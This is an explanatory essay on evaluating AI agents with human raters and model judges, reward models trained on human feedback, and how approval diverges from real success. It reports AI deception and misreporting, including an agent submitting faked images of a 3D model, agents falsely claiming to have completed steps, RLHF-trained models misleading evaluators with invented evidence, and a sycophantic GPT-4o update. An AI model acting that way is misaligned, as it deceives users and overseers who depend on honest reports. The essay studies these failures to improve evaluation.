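Checking work is often easier than doing it. Anyone can hear that a voice-over sounds robotic or see that a video stops too early, and the freelancer's version shows what a good result looks like. But a person who cannot read structural drawings may not notice that a house would collapse if the rendering looks good.

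This problem grows as agents improve, because they stop making the mistakes that everyone can see. In an invented example, a rater without training in the field catches 98% of failures with an obvious fault but only 20% of those whose faults are all hidden:

| | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 5% | 40% |
| Share of failures with an obvious fault | 90% | 30% |
| Share of failures that the rater catches | 90% | 43% |
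| Success rate according to the rater | 14% | 74% |

The rater is equally skilled in both columns and accepts all the good work. Specificity falls from 90% to 43% only because the agent makes different mistakes. Reference episodes from the weak agent would not reveal this drop, and a majority vote would do little to correct it, because the raters would miss the same mistakes.

Experts catch more of the hidden faults, but their verdicts vary. Maintainers rejected almost a third of the changes their own projects had merged, and GDPval's professionals often disagreed about which of two deliverables was better. Some of this variation is error, and some comes from differences in taste or in views of what the client needs.

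Raters who could not have done the work themselves can still provide good evidence of whether a client would accept it, since many clients are not experts either. The Remote Labor Index measures something close to this. But a client can accept a drawing and discover a fault in it only once building starts. To judge whether the work is correct, a rater needs the skill to check it or some other way to obtain the evidence.

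### Rubrics, smaller questions and better tools

Experts can write a rubric for other people to apply, but Mazeika and colleagues found in early trials that detailed rubrics were often not enough to decide whether a project was complete. A design could meet every criterion and still fall below professional standards. They chose an overall judgement with a written explanation instead. They do not report how much worse the rubrics did, so this is more a practical lesson than a measured result. A rubric also covers only the faults its author thought of, so it is poor at catching unusual side effects.

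Splitting the work into smaller questions has better support, at least for consistency. The annotators in *OSWorld-Pro* agreed closely about thousands of individual steps. However, Wang and colleagues did not test whether their method finds more errors than a single verdict on the whole episode. Splitting can also hide faults, because a rater who sees only one part cannot tell whether it matches the others. In the Remote Labor Index, 14.8% of agents' deliverables had inconsistencies, such as a house that looked different from one 3D view to the next.

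Raters can also use tools to inspect the evidence. The evaluators in the Remote Labor Index had a website that could open dozens of file types, from spreadsheets to 3D models. Such tools help when an agent misrepresents its work. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the newer results, describes a 3D modelling task in which GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of the finished object. The deception became visible only when someone opened the 3D model and looked at its shape.

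The clearest measurements of how tools affect judging come from models acting as judges, and the results are mixed. In *AgentHorizon*, GPT-5.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 68.6% on the hard items when it received the whole recording at once, and 80.9% when it could search the recording and open screenshots as needed. Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model, fell from 77.6% to 70.4%. The two setups also differed in other ways, so the tools may not explain the whole change for either model.

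OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* compared a tool-based review with human experts more directly, in an audit of another coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter first flagged 286 of 731 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and identified 249 as broken.

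The engineers' main objection was that the tests checked too little in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review with AI agents. OpenAI describes the agents' review as conservative, but nobody independently established which verdicts were right, so the engineers may have found more real faults or may have been too strict. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

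A direct test would have the same people judge long episodes with known faults, with and without a tool, and compare their accuracy and speed. The swapped recordings in *AgentHorizon* would suit this test well because they already contain known failures that look like competent work. Researchers could include both experts and non-experts to measure how much of the difference in skill a tool can make up for.

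## Models that stand in for human raters

An automatic judge is a model that gives the verdict a human rater would otherwise give. Most automatic judges of agents are general vision-language models given a prompt but no special training. Researchers test how far to trust a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's on the same episodes, so human judgement remains the standard.

### What the judge receives

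*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompt for one such judge. The benchmark has 133 tasks on a simulated iPhone, whose 26 apps hold the messages, payments and travel plans of one invented user. The judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, receives the instruction, a rubric of 4 to 13 criteria, each action with a screenshot from before it, a screenshot of the final state and the agent's answer. It returns a verdict on each criterion and on the whole task, with reasons.

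A judge can also work from a selection of the screenshots. Wang and colleagues, who collected the 931 phone episodes with human verdicts, built a simple judge that takes the instruction, the actions and 48 evenly spaced screenshots at reduced size as input. With only the final screenshot, it judged 80.5% to 85.5% of episodes correctly, depending on the underlying model. Adding the other screenshots raised accuracy by two to seven percentage points. In *AgentHorizon*, by contrast, a judge with only the final screenshot did no better than guessing.

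More screenshots help only if the judge can still read them. With the total number of pixels fixed, the judge was three to four points less accurate with 192 tiny screenshots than with 48 larger ones.

Judging each screenshot separately has a different problem, which is that every screenshot is another chance to detect success wrongly. When Jang and colleagues counted a criterion as met if any single step seemed to satisfy it, their judge wrongly marked 188 criteria as met, compared with 79 for the judge that was given the whole episode. If a judge wrongly detects success in 1% of screenshots, and its errors are independent, it will do so at least once in 26% of episodes with 30 screenshots.

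### SIMA 2's scorer

In the experiments where SIMA 2 learned new skills on its own, Google DeepMind's team replaced human raters with a Gemini model. *SIMA 2* describes how Gemini scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. The team adjusted the prompt until the scores matched human preferences between pairs of videos in a small set.

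Preferences can show whether the scores put videos in the right order, but not whether the threshold for success is right. Suppose three videos score 30, 45 and 70 under one prompt, and 55, 65 and 80 under another. Both prompts rank the videos in the same order, so they fit the preferences equally well, but with a threshold of 50 the first gives one success and the second gives three. Checking the threshold also requires human verdicts of success or failure. SIMA 2's developers collected both kinds of judgement, but they describe tuning this rubric only on the preferences.

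In ASKA, the Viking survival game, the agent initially scored at least 50 on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of practice, it reached that score on all of them, and its average score was higher than experienced human players'. The same scorer also supplied the training signal, so the higher scores are weak evidence on their own. The researchers also gave instructions by hand to a version that had practised on tasks set by Gemini, which is a more independent check. That version got much further through the game than the original agent and built a shelter within an hour.

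### How accurate judges have been

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, April 2025) was the first large test of judges for web agents. It compared 12 judges with expert verdicts on 1,302 episodes from four agents. The main measure was precision, the share of episodes accepted by the judge that the experts also accepted. The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and accepted 83.1% of the true successes. The benchmarks' own programmatic checks had a higher precision, 83.8%, but accepted only 55.9% of the true successes.

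Precision depends on the agents as well as the judge. If $p$ is the share of true successes, $s$ the judge's sensitivity and $c$ its specificity, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{p\,s}{p\,s+(1-p)(1-c)}$$

The agents' success rates in this test were mostly low, between 9% and 55% on three of the benchmarks. If 30% of all episodes were successes, the best judge must have wrongly accepted about 15% of the failures. With the same error rates, its precision would be 84% on a set where half the episodes succeed. A precision below 70% therefore means users could not trust an individual "success" verdict from these judges, but it does not mean the judges were wrong about 30% of all episodes.

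In June 2026, Jang and colleagues reported much closer agreement for their iPhone judge. On 128 Claude Opus 4.6 episodes, it gave the same verdict as a person 89% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. The four annotators judged separate groups of episodes, so there is no figure for agreement between annotators. The judge's kappa with each annotator ranged from 0.64 to 0.92.

The full-size GPT-5.4 was not a better judge than the chosen model, which is a smaller version of it. GPT-5.4 had a kappa of only 0.51, wrongly rejecting 27 of the 128 episodes and wrongly accepting one. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest kappa, 0.79.

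The phone-agent study of August 2026 tested 30 judges, pairing each of six methods with each of five models. Their accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. The simple judge with 48 screenshots, run on Gemini 3 Flash, was the most accurate at 90.9%. Compared with more elaborate methods on the same models, the simple judge was significantly more accurate in 15 of 25 comparisons and significantly less accurate in none. With GPT-5-mini, it used about 3,500 tokens per episode, while one of the elaborate methods used 21,900.

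The best judge agreed with the final human labels slightly more often than two raters had agreed with each other before discussion. It is therefore comparable to a single rater, but probably not better, because the raters' discussion had already improved the final labels.

In November 2026, Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *EVIDENT*, tested a judge that turns the screenshots into text first. It works in three steps:

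1. It lists the text and other relevant details visible in each screenshot.
2. It matches the claims in the agent's answer, and a list of things the agent should have checked, to items in that evidence.
3. It decides whether the evidence supports them.

This judge agreed with people on 91% of verdicts in 126 episodes, with a kappa of 0.86. Agreement was 89% to 97%, depending on episode length, when the judge worked from extracted evidence, and 58% to 72% when the same model judged the same episodes from images. Extracted evidence improved agreement for both short and long episodes.

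The judge also checks whether what the agent saw supports its apparent success, which is a stricter test than whether it completed the task. One agent gave a plausible answer when it recommended a data course as suitable for beginners, but it had not left the website's front page to check. For an agent based on Gemini, the judge counted 83.2% of tasks as apparently successful but only 48.6% as successes supported by what the agent had seen. Three people reviewed all 27 of that agent's episodes in which the judge had found an apparent success without the required evidence, and they unanimously confirmed the judge's finding in 25.

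### Which mistakes remain

Some model judges accept an agent's claims about its own actions. In one web task, an agent had to open the item in the second row and second column of a page. It opened an item in the first row but wrote that it had chosen the right one, and the judge accepted this. Lù and colleagues also describe an agent that reported applying a search filter after several failed attempts, and the judge repeated the claim in its reasons.

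Judges also often overlook part of the instruction. When a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box, the agent only put it in the basket, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. In the phone study, judges based on Qwen2.5-VL-72B made many such mistakes. With this model, at least four of the five methods misjudged 78 episodes, and 71 of these were failures that the judges had accepted. In many of them, the agent had done only part of the task or ignored a condition such as "nearest".

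With GPT-5-mini, the same methods tended to be too strict. Of 48 episodes that nearly all of them misjudged, 30 were successes they had rejected. The most common cause was relying too heavily on the last screenshot, which did not show tasks the agent had completed earlier. A single instruction to be stricter or more generous cannot correct both tendencies.

Evaluators can combine judges to balance precision against the share of successes detected. With GPT-5-mini, accepting an episode when at least three of the six methods accepted it gave a precision of 90.0% and detected 93.3% of successes. Requiring five votes raised precision to 95.1% but detected only 67.4% of successes.

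Extracting evidence creates a different weakness, because later steps cannot recover details that the extraction omits. In one episode, a product photograph supported the agent's answer, but the extracted text did not describe the relevant features. Other disagreements are about how much evidence is enough. A person and one model accepted a set of search results, while two other models expected the agent to open the city's page of alerts.

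Judges have also been poor at detecting side effects. In *AgentRewardBench*, a judge based on GPT-4o mini was asked about them separately, and at most about 7% of its warnings were correct. GPT-4o mini is an older, smaller model, but side effects were also the hardest kind of failure for the much stronger judges in *AgentHorizon* to name.

### Whether judges favour their own family

A judge model might be lenient towards an agent built on a related model, for example because the agent's reasoning resembles its own. Researchers have found this self-preference in models that judge chatbot answers, but not in the available tests with phone agents.

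Wang and colleagues compared how often judge models wrongly accepted failures by agents from their own family and from other families, allowing for differences between judges and agents. The Qwen judge's rate was 8.8 percentage points lower for its own family. The GPT-5-mini judge's rate was 2.1 points higher for its own family, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

When Jang and colleagues rescored episodes of two OpenAI agents with Gemini 3 Flash, it accepted on average 3 percentage points more of them than the OpenAI judge did. Claude Opus 4.6 also showed no sign of favouring its own episodes. It accepted 30.5% of them, a lower share than four of the other five judges did.

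These results make a large general bias unlikely for the models tested, but they cover only a few families. Two related models can also make the same errors even if neither is lenient. If both misread the same icon, for example, the judge will miss the agent's mistake. A judge from another family is therefore still a useful check.

### Judging robots

Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, survey about 150 ways of checking robot behaviour, from human raters to signals inside the robot's own model. They find a trade-off between how easy a verdict is to get and how much it reveals about the task. A learned judge can easily score every frame of a video, but its errors depend on how similar the video is to the ones researchers tested it on. They cite a study in which leading models made mistakes that people would easily avoid, such as accepting a failed attempt to open a drawer.

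They also argue that an agreement rate does not separate wrong acceptances from wrong rejections, and that it often comes without a margin of error. With 100 clips, for example, observed agreement of 90% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 84% to 96%. The rate also applies only to the kind of recording tested. One judge was eight points less accurate on videos generated by a world model, which predicts what a robot's camera would see, than on real recordings of the same tasks. The survey lists two benchmarks that rank robot policies from generated videos, although the judge's errors on such videos had not been measured.

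*R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight vision-language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters as judges of robot videos. Each model first describes two videos separately, covering how smoothly the robot moves, its progress on the task and its visible contact with objects. It then compares the descriptions and chooses the better attempt. The Bradley-Terry model turns these choices into a ranking.

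Three people judged 200 pairs of videos, and the researchers used their majority choice as the standard. The models' choices matched the majority on 78% to 87% of pairs from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks, and on 88.5% to 93% of pairs from simulated copies of seven real tabletop tasks. When the researchers swapped the order of the two videos, the models chose the same video 91.5% of the time. When the videos were nearly equal, the models chose the one shown first slightly more often, so the researchers randomised the order.

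In the tabletop tasks, the models' rankings closely followed the success rates on a real robot, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.957. The policies were fairly easy to rank, because three of the six succeeded in 54% to 66% of real trials and the other three in at most 7%. Nine of the 15 pairs therefore included one strong policy and one very weak one. The models did not consistently agree on the order of the two best policies, which were only 2.1 points apart. Some of the researchers work for Sharpa, the company that makes the robot, so a test by another laboratory would be valuable.

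### Good rankings from unreliable verdicts

The LIBERO results show that a judge can be less accurate on single comparisons and still produce a slightly better ranking. Gemma3-4B agreed with people on 78% of pairs, the lowest of the eight models, while Qwen3-VL-32B agreed on 87%, the highest. But Gemma's ranking had a correlation of 0.829 with the success rates, compared with 0.813 for Qwen's.

The average of many verdicts can be reliable even when each one is uncertain. Suppose people would prefer policy A to policy B in 70% of pairs, and a judge agrees with them 80% of the time, whichever policy they prefer. The judge then chooses A in $0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.2=62\%$ of pairs. After 2,000 comparisons, the standard error is about 1 percentage point, so A's lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. The judge's verdict on a single pair of videos will still be wrong one time in five.

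The phone study found the same pattern with success rates. Its most accurate judge misjudged about one episode in eleven, but the success rates it gave for 24 combinations of agent and benchmark correlated at 0.97 with those from human raters. Across the 30 judges, those with higher balanced accuracy generally ranked agents better, while precision was unrelated to ranking quality. This makes sense because a judge can get high precision by accepting only the most obvious successes, and such a judge may miss the difference between two good agents.

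Like human raters, a judge can still get the order wrong if it makes more errors about one agent than another. This happened on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of common kinds of website:

| Agent | Success rate according to people | According to a GPT-4o judge | Difference (people minus judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | −9.0 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | −7.7 |
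| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | −19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | −5.2 |

The judge scored all four agents too high, but overrated Qwen2.5-VL by a much larger margin and placed it above GPT-4o. In the phone study, an agent's rank could shift by up to 13 places depending on the judge.

### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

Researchers can measure a judge's bias by asking people to rate a random sample of the same episodes. The judge rates all $N$ episodes, and people also rate $n$ of them. If $J$ is the judge's verdict and $H$ the human one, each counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure, the corrected success rate is

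$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(H_j-J_j)$$

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The first term is the share of all episodes that the judge accepts. The second is the average difference between human ratings and the judge's ratings on the episodes that both rated. If the judge accepts 60% of all episodes and people are 8 percentage points stricter on the sample, the corrected rate is 52%.

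Researchers could also ignore the judge and use the human sample alone. To see what the judge adds, suppose it has rated 2,000 episodes and people have rated 200 of them:

| | People accept | People reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 106 | 22 | 128 |
| Judge rejects | 6 | 66 | 72 |
| Total | 112 | 88 | 200 |

People accepted 56% of this sample and the judge accepted 64%, a difference of 8 points. But the judge accepted only 60% of all 2,000 episodes, so the sample was probably a little easier than the rest by chance. The corrected rate of 52% allows for this, while the human ratings of the sample alone would give 56%.

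The correction also reduces the statistical uncertainty. Its standard error is approximately

$$\text{SE}\approx\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_J^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_{H-J}^2}{n}}$$

where $\sigma_J^2$ is the variance of the judge's verdicts and $\sigma_{H-J}^2$ the variance of the differences. In this example it is 2.8 points, compared with 3.5 for the 200 human verdicts alone. The combination is about as precise as 320 human verdicts.

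The judge saves more human verdicts the more often it agrees with people. They disagree on 14% of the sample here. If they disagreed on only 5%, with errors equally common in both directions, the same 200 human verdicts would give as precise an estimate as about 670 without the judge. If they disagreed on 25%, the judge would add almost nothing. Researchers can limit the damage from a poor judge by multiplying both of its terms in the formula by a weight between 0, which leaves only the human sample, and 1.

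Robotics researchers use the same idea to correct simulations. Wan and colleagues describe SureSim, which pairs a few real trials with simulated ones and shifts the simulated result by the average difference between them.

### When the correction fails

The sample has to be random. If people check only the episodes the judge accepted, they will find its wrong acceptances but miss its wrong rejections. In the example, they would reject 22 of 128 accepted episodes and lower the rate from 60% to about 50%, which is too low. Researchers can still check all suspicious episodes for other purposes, but they need a separate random sample for the correction.

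A correction measured on one agent may also be wrong for another. On WebArena, the judge scored GPT-4o 7.7 points higher than people did. Subtracting 7.7 points from Qwen2.5-VL's score gives about 45%, but people accepted only 33.3% of its episodes.

In the more recent iPhone study, agreement between the judge and human raters was 89% for Claude Opus 4.6, but 75% for Gemini 3 Flash (kappa 0.49) and 81% for GPT-5.4 Mini (kappa 0.60). Based on the published pass rates, the judge's pass rate was 3.9 percentage points higher than the human one for Opus and about 6 points lower for each of the other two agents. A correction based on Opus would therefore lower the other agents' scores, which are already below the human ratings.

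Several problems weaken this evidence. The paper also lists six wrong acceptances and eight wrong rejections for Opus, which would make the judge slightly too strict and contradicts the pass rates. Each of the other agents had only 32 episodes, so a difference of 6 points amounts to two episodes. A single annotator judged each of these episodes without the calibration used for the first set, which may also have lowered agreement. Still, it isn't safe to assume from these results that one correction fits all three agents.

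Differences between tasks can cause the same problem within one agent's results. For Opus, the judge's errors were all wrong acceptances on single-app tasks and all wrong rejections on multi-app tasks, so they partly cancelled out in the overall score. Applying the overall correction to each category would hide both kinds of error, so researchers who report separate scores need a human-rated sample for each category.

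Retraining an agent, changing the judge's prompt or moving to a new version of the judge can also make an old correction invalid. Wan and colleagues make this point about SureSim, whose developers had tested only a single fixed policy. Even a fresh correction only brings the score to what the human raters would have given. If the raters overlook the same hidden fault as the judge, their verdicts don't differ, so the correction doesn't account for the fault.

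### What to automate and what to leave to people

The strongest argument for automatic judges is the number of judgements they can make. In the robot study by Wang and colleagues, comparing six policies with 2,000 video pairs for each pair of policies requires 30,000 judgements. At one minute each, these would take a person 500 hours, and the researchers repeated the evaluation with eight models. Automatic judges can also rescore every episode when a rubric changes, which few teams could do with human raters.

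Model judges are often better than code at evaluating tasks that allow several outcomes, and in *AgentRewardBench* they missed far fewer successes than code did. Recent judges can agree with human raters closely enough to be useful for comparing versions of an agent during development, where an occasional wrong verdict does little harm.

One reason to keep human raters is that model judges can still accept an agent's false report or miss a detail in an image, and they have a poor record of judging side effects. The models in these tests are older than the best ones in late 2026, and newer judges will probably make fewer mistakes. But GPT-5.4 did worse than its smaller version, so researchers should test a new judge before assuming it is an improvement.

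People are also needed to measure the judge's accuracy on the agent being evaluated. Nam and colleagues could report 91% agreement only because people had also judged 126 episodes.

For most evaluations, it seems best to have a judge score every episode and people rate a random sample for each new agent. The sample can be small if the judge agrees closely with people and the agents' scores are far apart. Researchers need more human ratings when two agents have similar scores, because even a slight bias in the judge's scoring could decide which ranks higher. People should also check individual episodes when the verdict has serious consequences, such as whether an agent sent money to the right account, because a judge that is accurate on average can still be wrong about a particular episode.

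## When the same judgements also train the agent

Developers can also train an agent on people's judgements. They first train a reward model to predict how people would judge a piece of behaviour. The agent then learns by reinforcement, with the reward model's predictions in place of a programmed reward.

Using human judgements to train an agent as well as evaluate it can make the evaluation less reliable. An agent that has only imitated people has had no chance to learn what raters overlook, so it misleads them only by accident. Training on raters' judgements rewards the agent whenever they would approve, even if they would be wrong. Its success rate can then rise either because it does more of what people ask or because its failures have become harder to spot.

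### Turning marks on a recording into a reward

DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team trained a Playhouse agent this way in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The team started with an agent trained by behavioural cloning that was already competent enough for people to work with. People gave this agent instructions, and raters later watched recordings from its point of view and marked moments when it had made progress or gone wrong. When the instruction was to put the orange duck on the bedroom shelf, picking up the duck counted as progress, while entering the wrong room or knocking things over counted as mistakes. The team collected about 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode.

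Reward models often learn from comparisons between two attempts at the same task. In the Playhouse, each episode had its own rooms, conversation and requests, so two episodes were hard to compare. The team instead compared two moments from the same episode. If a rater marked progress between them, that counted as a preference for the later moment, while a marked mistake counted as a preference for the earlier one. The team calls this an "inter-temporal Bradley-Terry" model because it applies the Bradley-Terry formula to points in time rather than to rival agents.

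A neural network assigns a utility $U$ to everything the agent has observed so far. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the utilities at an earlier time $t_1$ and a later time $t_2$. The loss for this pair is

$$L=\begin{cases}-\ln\sigma(u_2-u_1) & \text{if there are only positive marks between } t_1 \text{ and } t_2\\[2pt] -\ln\sigma(u_1-u_2) & \text{if there are only negative marks}\\[2pt] C\,(u_2-u_1)^2 & \text{if there are no marks}\end{cases}$$

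where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $C$ sets the weight of the unmarked stretches. The model ignores pairs with both kinds of mark between them. If a rater marked progress and the utility rose by 1, the loss is 0.31. If the utility fell by 1, the loss is 1.31. The last line keeps the utility steady while nothing important happens.

The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

$$r_t=U(x_{\le t+1})-U(x_{\le t})$$

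Before discounting, the rewards in an episode add up to its final utility minus its initial utility. An agent that picks up the duck and drops it again therefore gains no net reward if the utility returns to its earlier value.

The team also created artificial failures by replacing the instruction or the agent's reply in a third of the episodes with one from another episode, so that the model would learn to check the behaviour against the request. The agent then practised with recorded setters, much as in the Standardised Test Suite, while it continued to learn from human demonstrations.

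### What the training achieved

For the main recorded test, the team chose 162 scenarios from episodes in which people had tried to challenge an agent, and generated ten continuations of each. Raters judged the new agent successful significantly more often than the agent trained only by imitation. It also outperformed an imitation agent with more than twice as many parameters. In live sessions it succeeded 89% of the time, about 93% of the human level, and finished tasks sooner than the imitation agent.

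The agent had been trained on raters' judgements, so higher ratings alone would be weak evidence that it had improved. The scripted tasks provide a more independent check because they are scored by code that never supplied the agent's reward. The code reads the objects' positions, so a misleading camera angle cannot affect the score. On instructions to put one object next to another, the new agent succeeded about twice as often as the imitation agent.

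The team also trained agents on the rewards from the six scripted tasks. These agents did well on those tasks but poorly on the 162 scenarios that people judged. Scores on the scripted tasks were therefore useful for testing the agent trained on human marks, but misleading for agents trained on the tasks themselves.

The raters had watched from the agent's viewpoint, but setters in the live sessions also controlled a separate body and could look from elsewhere in the room. They might therefore have noticed if an agent had only learned to look successful through its own camera.

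A reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what raters have marked, and training changes the agent's behaviour. The team therefore tried repeating the whole cycle on requests to build a tower. It collected 55,000 episodes with the imitation agent, trained a new agent, and collected another 66,000 episodes with the new one. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) reports that the imitation agent succeeded 28% of the time, rising to 57% after one round of feedback and 72% after two, compared with 61% for people. This is a large improvement, but on one kind of task. In general, the method helped more with movement than with answering questions.

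New human judgements can correct a reward model that predicts those judgements poorly, but they don't help when the judgements themselves are wrong. The researchers warn that raters may find it easier to judge immediate progress than long-term consequences. An agent could then learn to avoid a necessary step that looks like a setback, such as taking a tower apart to rebuild it on a wider base.

### Learning from users in real time

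Raters can judge an agent as it acts instead of waiting for a recording. In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2023) trained an agent on the reactions of people who were playing a game with it. In the game, CerealBar, a leader and a follower move around a 3D world and collect sets of matching cards. A person leads by typing instructions, and the agent follows them. While the agent moves, the leader can press a button to approve or disapprove.

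The researchers count each approval as $+1$ and each disapproval as $-1$, and give action $i$ the reward

$$r_i=\operatorname{sgn}\sum\{\,f_j \mid w^a_i< w^f_j-d\le w^a_{i+1}\,\}$$

Here $f_j$ is a button press at time $w^f_j$, $w^a_i$ is the time at which the action starts, and $d$ is 0.2 seconds, an allowance for human reaction time. The reward is the sign of the total feedback that arrives during the action. Only 63.1% of actions received any feedback. Since people often wait to see where the agent is going, the researchers passed rewards back to earlier actions without feedback, which raised the share of actions with a reward to 82.2%. In a manual check, about 7% of the rewards were wrong.

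Over 11 rounds of play and retraining, with 46,573 instructions, the share of instructions the agent carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. This score came from crowd workers rather than from the button presses. The workers judged a sample of 800 instructions from each round afterwards, using an animation and a list of the cards the agent had reached.

Users also changed over the 11 rounds. For example, instructions that named several cards were relatively hard, and their share fell from 6.5% to 3.7%. To separate this change from the agent's learning, Suhr and Artzi ran the first and last agents side by side, without telling users which one they had. The first agent now scored 70.4% and the last 83.6%. About a fifth of the total improvement therefore came from users adapting, but a 13-point difference between the agents remained.

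Without this comparison, the rise in the share of actions that users approved, from 44.9% to 60.3%, would have been hard to interpret. It could have meant better behaviour, easier instructions or more generous users. The later judgements also showed an increase in unnecessary steps that the overall trend hid, from 5.8% of instructions in the first round to 6.3% in the last. Every other specific kind of error became less common.

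### An accurate reward model that did not help

NotYourRL, the team that came third in the first BASALT competition, also trained a reward model. Shah and colleagues report that it predicted the preferred video clip with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks, but training on its rewards did not visibly improve the agent. The team left the reward model out and submitted an agent trained by imitation.

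The team was short of time, so a program labelled the clips by fixed rules instead of having people judge them. It always ranked clips of a human demonstrator above clips of the agent, and clips of the agent above clips of a player acting at random. It also ranked clips from later in an episode above earlier ones, on the assumption that most of the reward comes near the end. This assumption fails if an agent spends ten minutes walking in circles, because the last minute is no better than the first.

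A model can predict such labels accurately without learning anything useful about the task. Suppose 70% of the pairs contrast a human with an agent, and the model gets 95% of these right because the human moves more smoothly. The other 30% compare two clips of the same agent, and the model gets only half of these right. Its overall accuracy is $0.7\times0.95+0.3\times0.5=81.5\%$. But the agent has to learn which of its own attempts was better, and the model can't provide that information. These numbers are invented, but NotYourRL suspected a similar problem, in which the good and bad examples were distinct but did not contain enough information about the task.

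This result means that developers have to test the agent itself, because accuracy on a fixed set of pairs does not show what the agent will learn from the reward. The result is not evidence that human preferences would have failed. The team expected them to work better, and DeepMind's marks did improve an agent, although with far more data and in a different environment.

### How approval and success come apart

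NotYourRL's agent did not visibly improve, so anyone watching could tell that the reward had not worked. A more serious problem arises when training changes the agent and raters like the result for the wrong reason.

The simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object comes from a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the one in which the hand came closer to its goal. Some clips happened to show the hand in front of the object, people preferred them, and training made such positions more common, so the behaviour could emerge without any notion of deception. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases in which learning systems found unexpected solutions, also describes how the researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

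The earlier formula for rating errors gives the effect of this training on a measured success rate. Suppose an agent truly succeeds in 50% of its episodes, and raters accept 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures, so the agent scores 50%. If training only makes its failures more convincing and raters now accept 30% of them, the score rises to 60%. If raters accept 40% of the failures and true success falls to 45%, the score rises to 62.5% even though the agent has become worse.

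### Language models that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this effect on tasks with known answers. One language model answered questions about long texts and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. The researchers trained both models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or from an automatic imitation of that feedback. New evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, without knowing whether it was produced before or after the training.

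| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Human verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Votes from a public chatbot site | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Two simple tests, similar to those people write | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but correctness barely changed. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and spent slightly longer on programs written after the training, so they were not being lazy. The trained model supported its wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests an evaluator wrote.

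When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

These were small models from 2023 and 2024 that produced text rather than acting in an environment. The time limits also mattered, because the correct answers came from people who had as long as they wanted. But judging an agent's long episode or finished report is difficult in similar ways. A rater with ten minutes may run the obvious checks on a spreadsheet and miss the one wrong formula.

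Later work extends the concern to agents that use tools. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents rewarded only for the visible outcome in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. In nearly every episode of one task, the agents broke rules that the evaluation did not check. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that some trained models begin to respond to features of the evaluation itself, such as signs that it will be used for training. Their behaviour under test may then be a poor guide to what they do elsewhere.

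### When the reward is also the test

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from users both to train and to evaluate an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, its commercial chatbot model. The update made several changes, including adding a new reward based on these reactions. Before the release, the company compared the new version with the old one on a small group of users, with the same kind of reactions among the measures. Users liked the new version in this test, but after the release many complained that it flattered them excessively, and OpenAI withdrew it.

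Training on approval was likely to increase approval whether the answers had become more useful or just more pleasing, so the comparison could not show which had happened. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the withdrawal, some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly "off", but the company went ahead because of the good results from users. The testers were few and their impression was vague, but it depended less on the new reward than the users' reactions did.

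OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked good alone, may have combined to produce the flattery, so the new reward may not have been the only cause. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping the flattery in check. Developers of agents could have the same problem if users approve a cheerful report that a task is finished before opening the file.

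### Leaderboards as targets

Developers can also optimise for human votes without a reward model, by choosing which version of a system to publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025) studied this on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people submit a request and vote between two anonymous chatbots. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there in the month before it released Llama 4. The site let some companies test variants privately and publish only the scores they wanted.

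Choosing the best of many noisy scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. If each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 rating points, the highest-scoring of 27 identical variants will score about 20 points too high on average, and the highest-scoring of three about 8 points too high. New votes on the chosen variant would remove this bias if the developer cannot discard them too.

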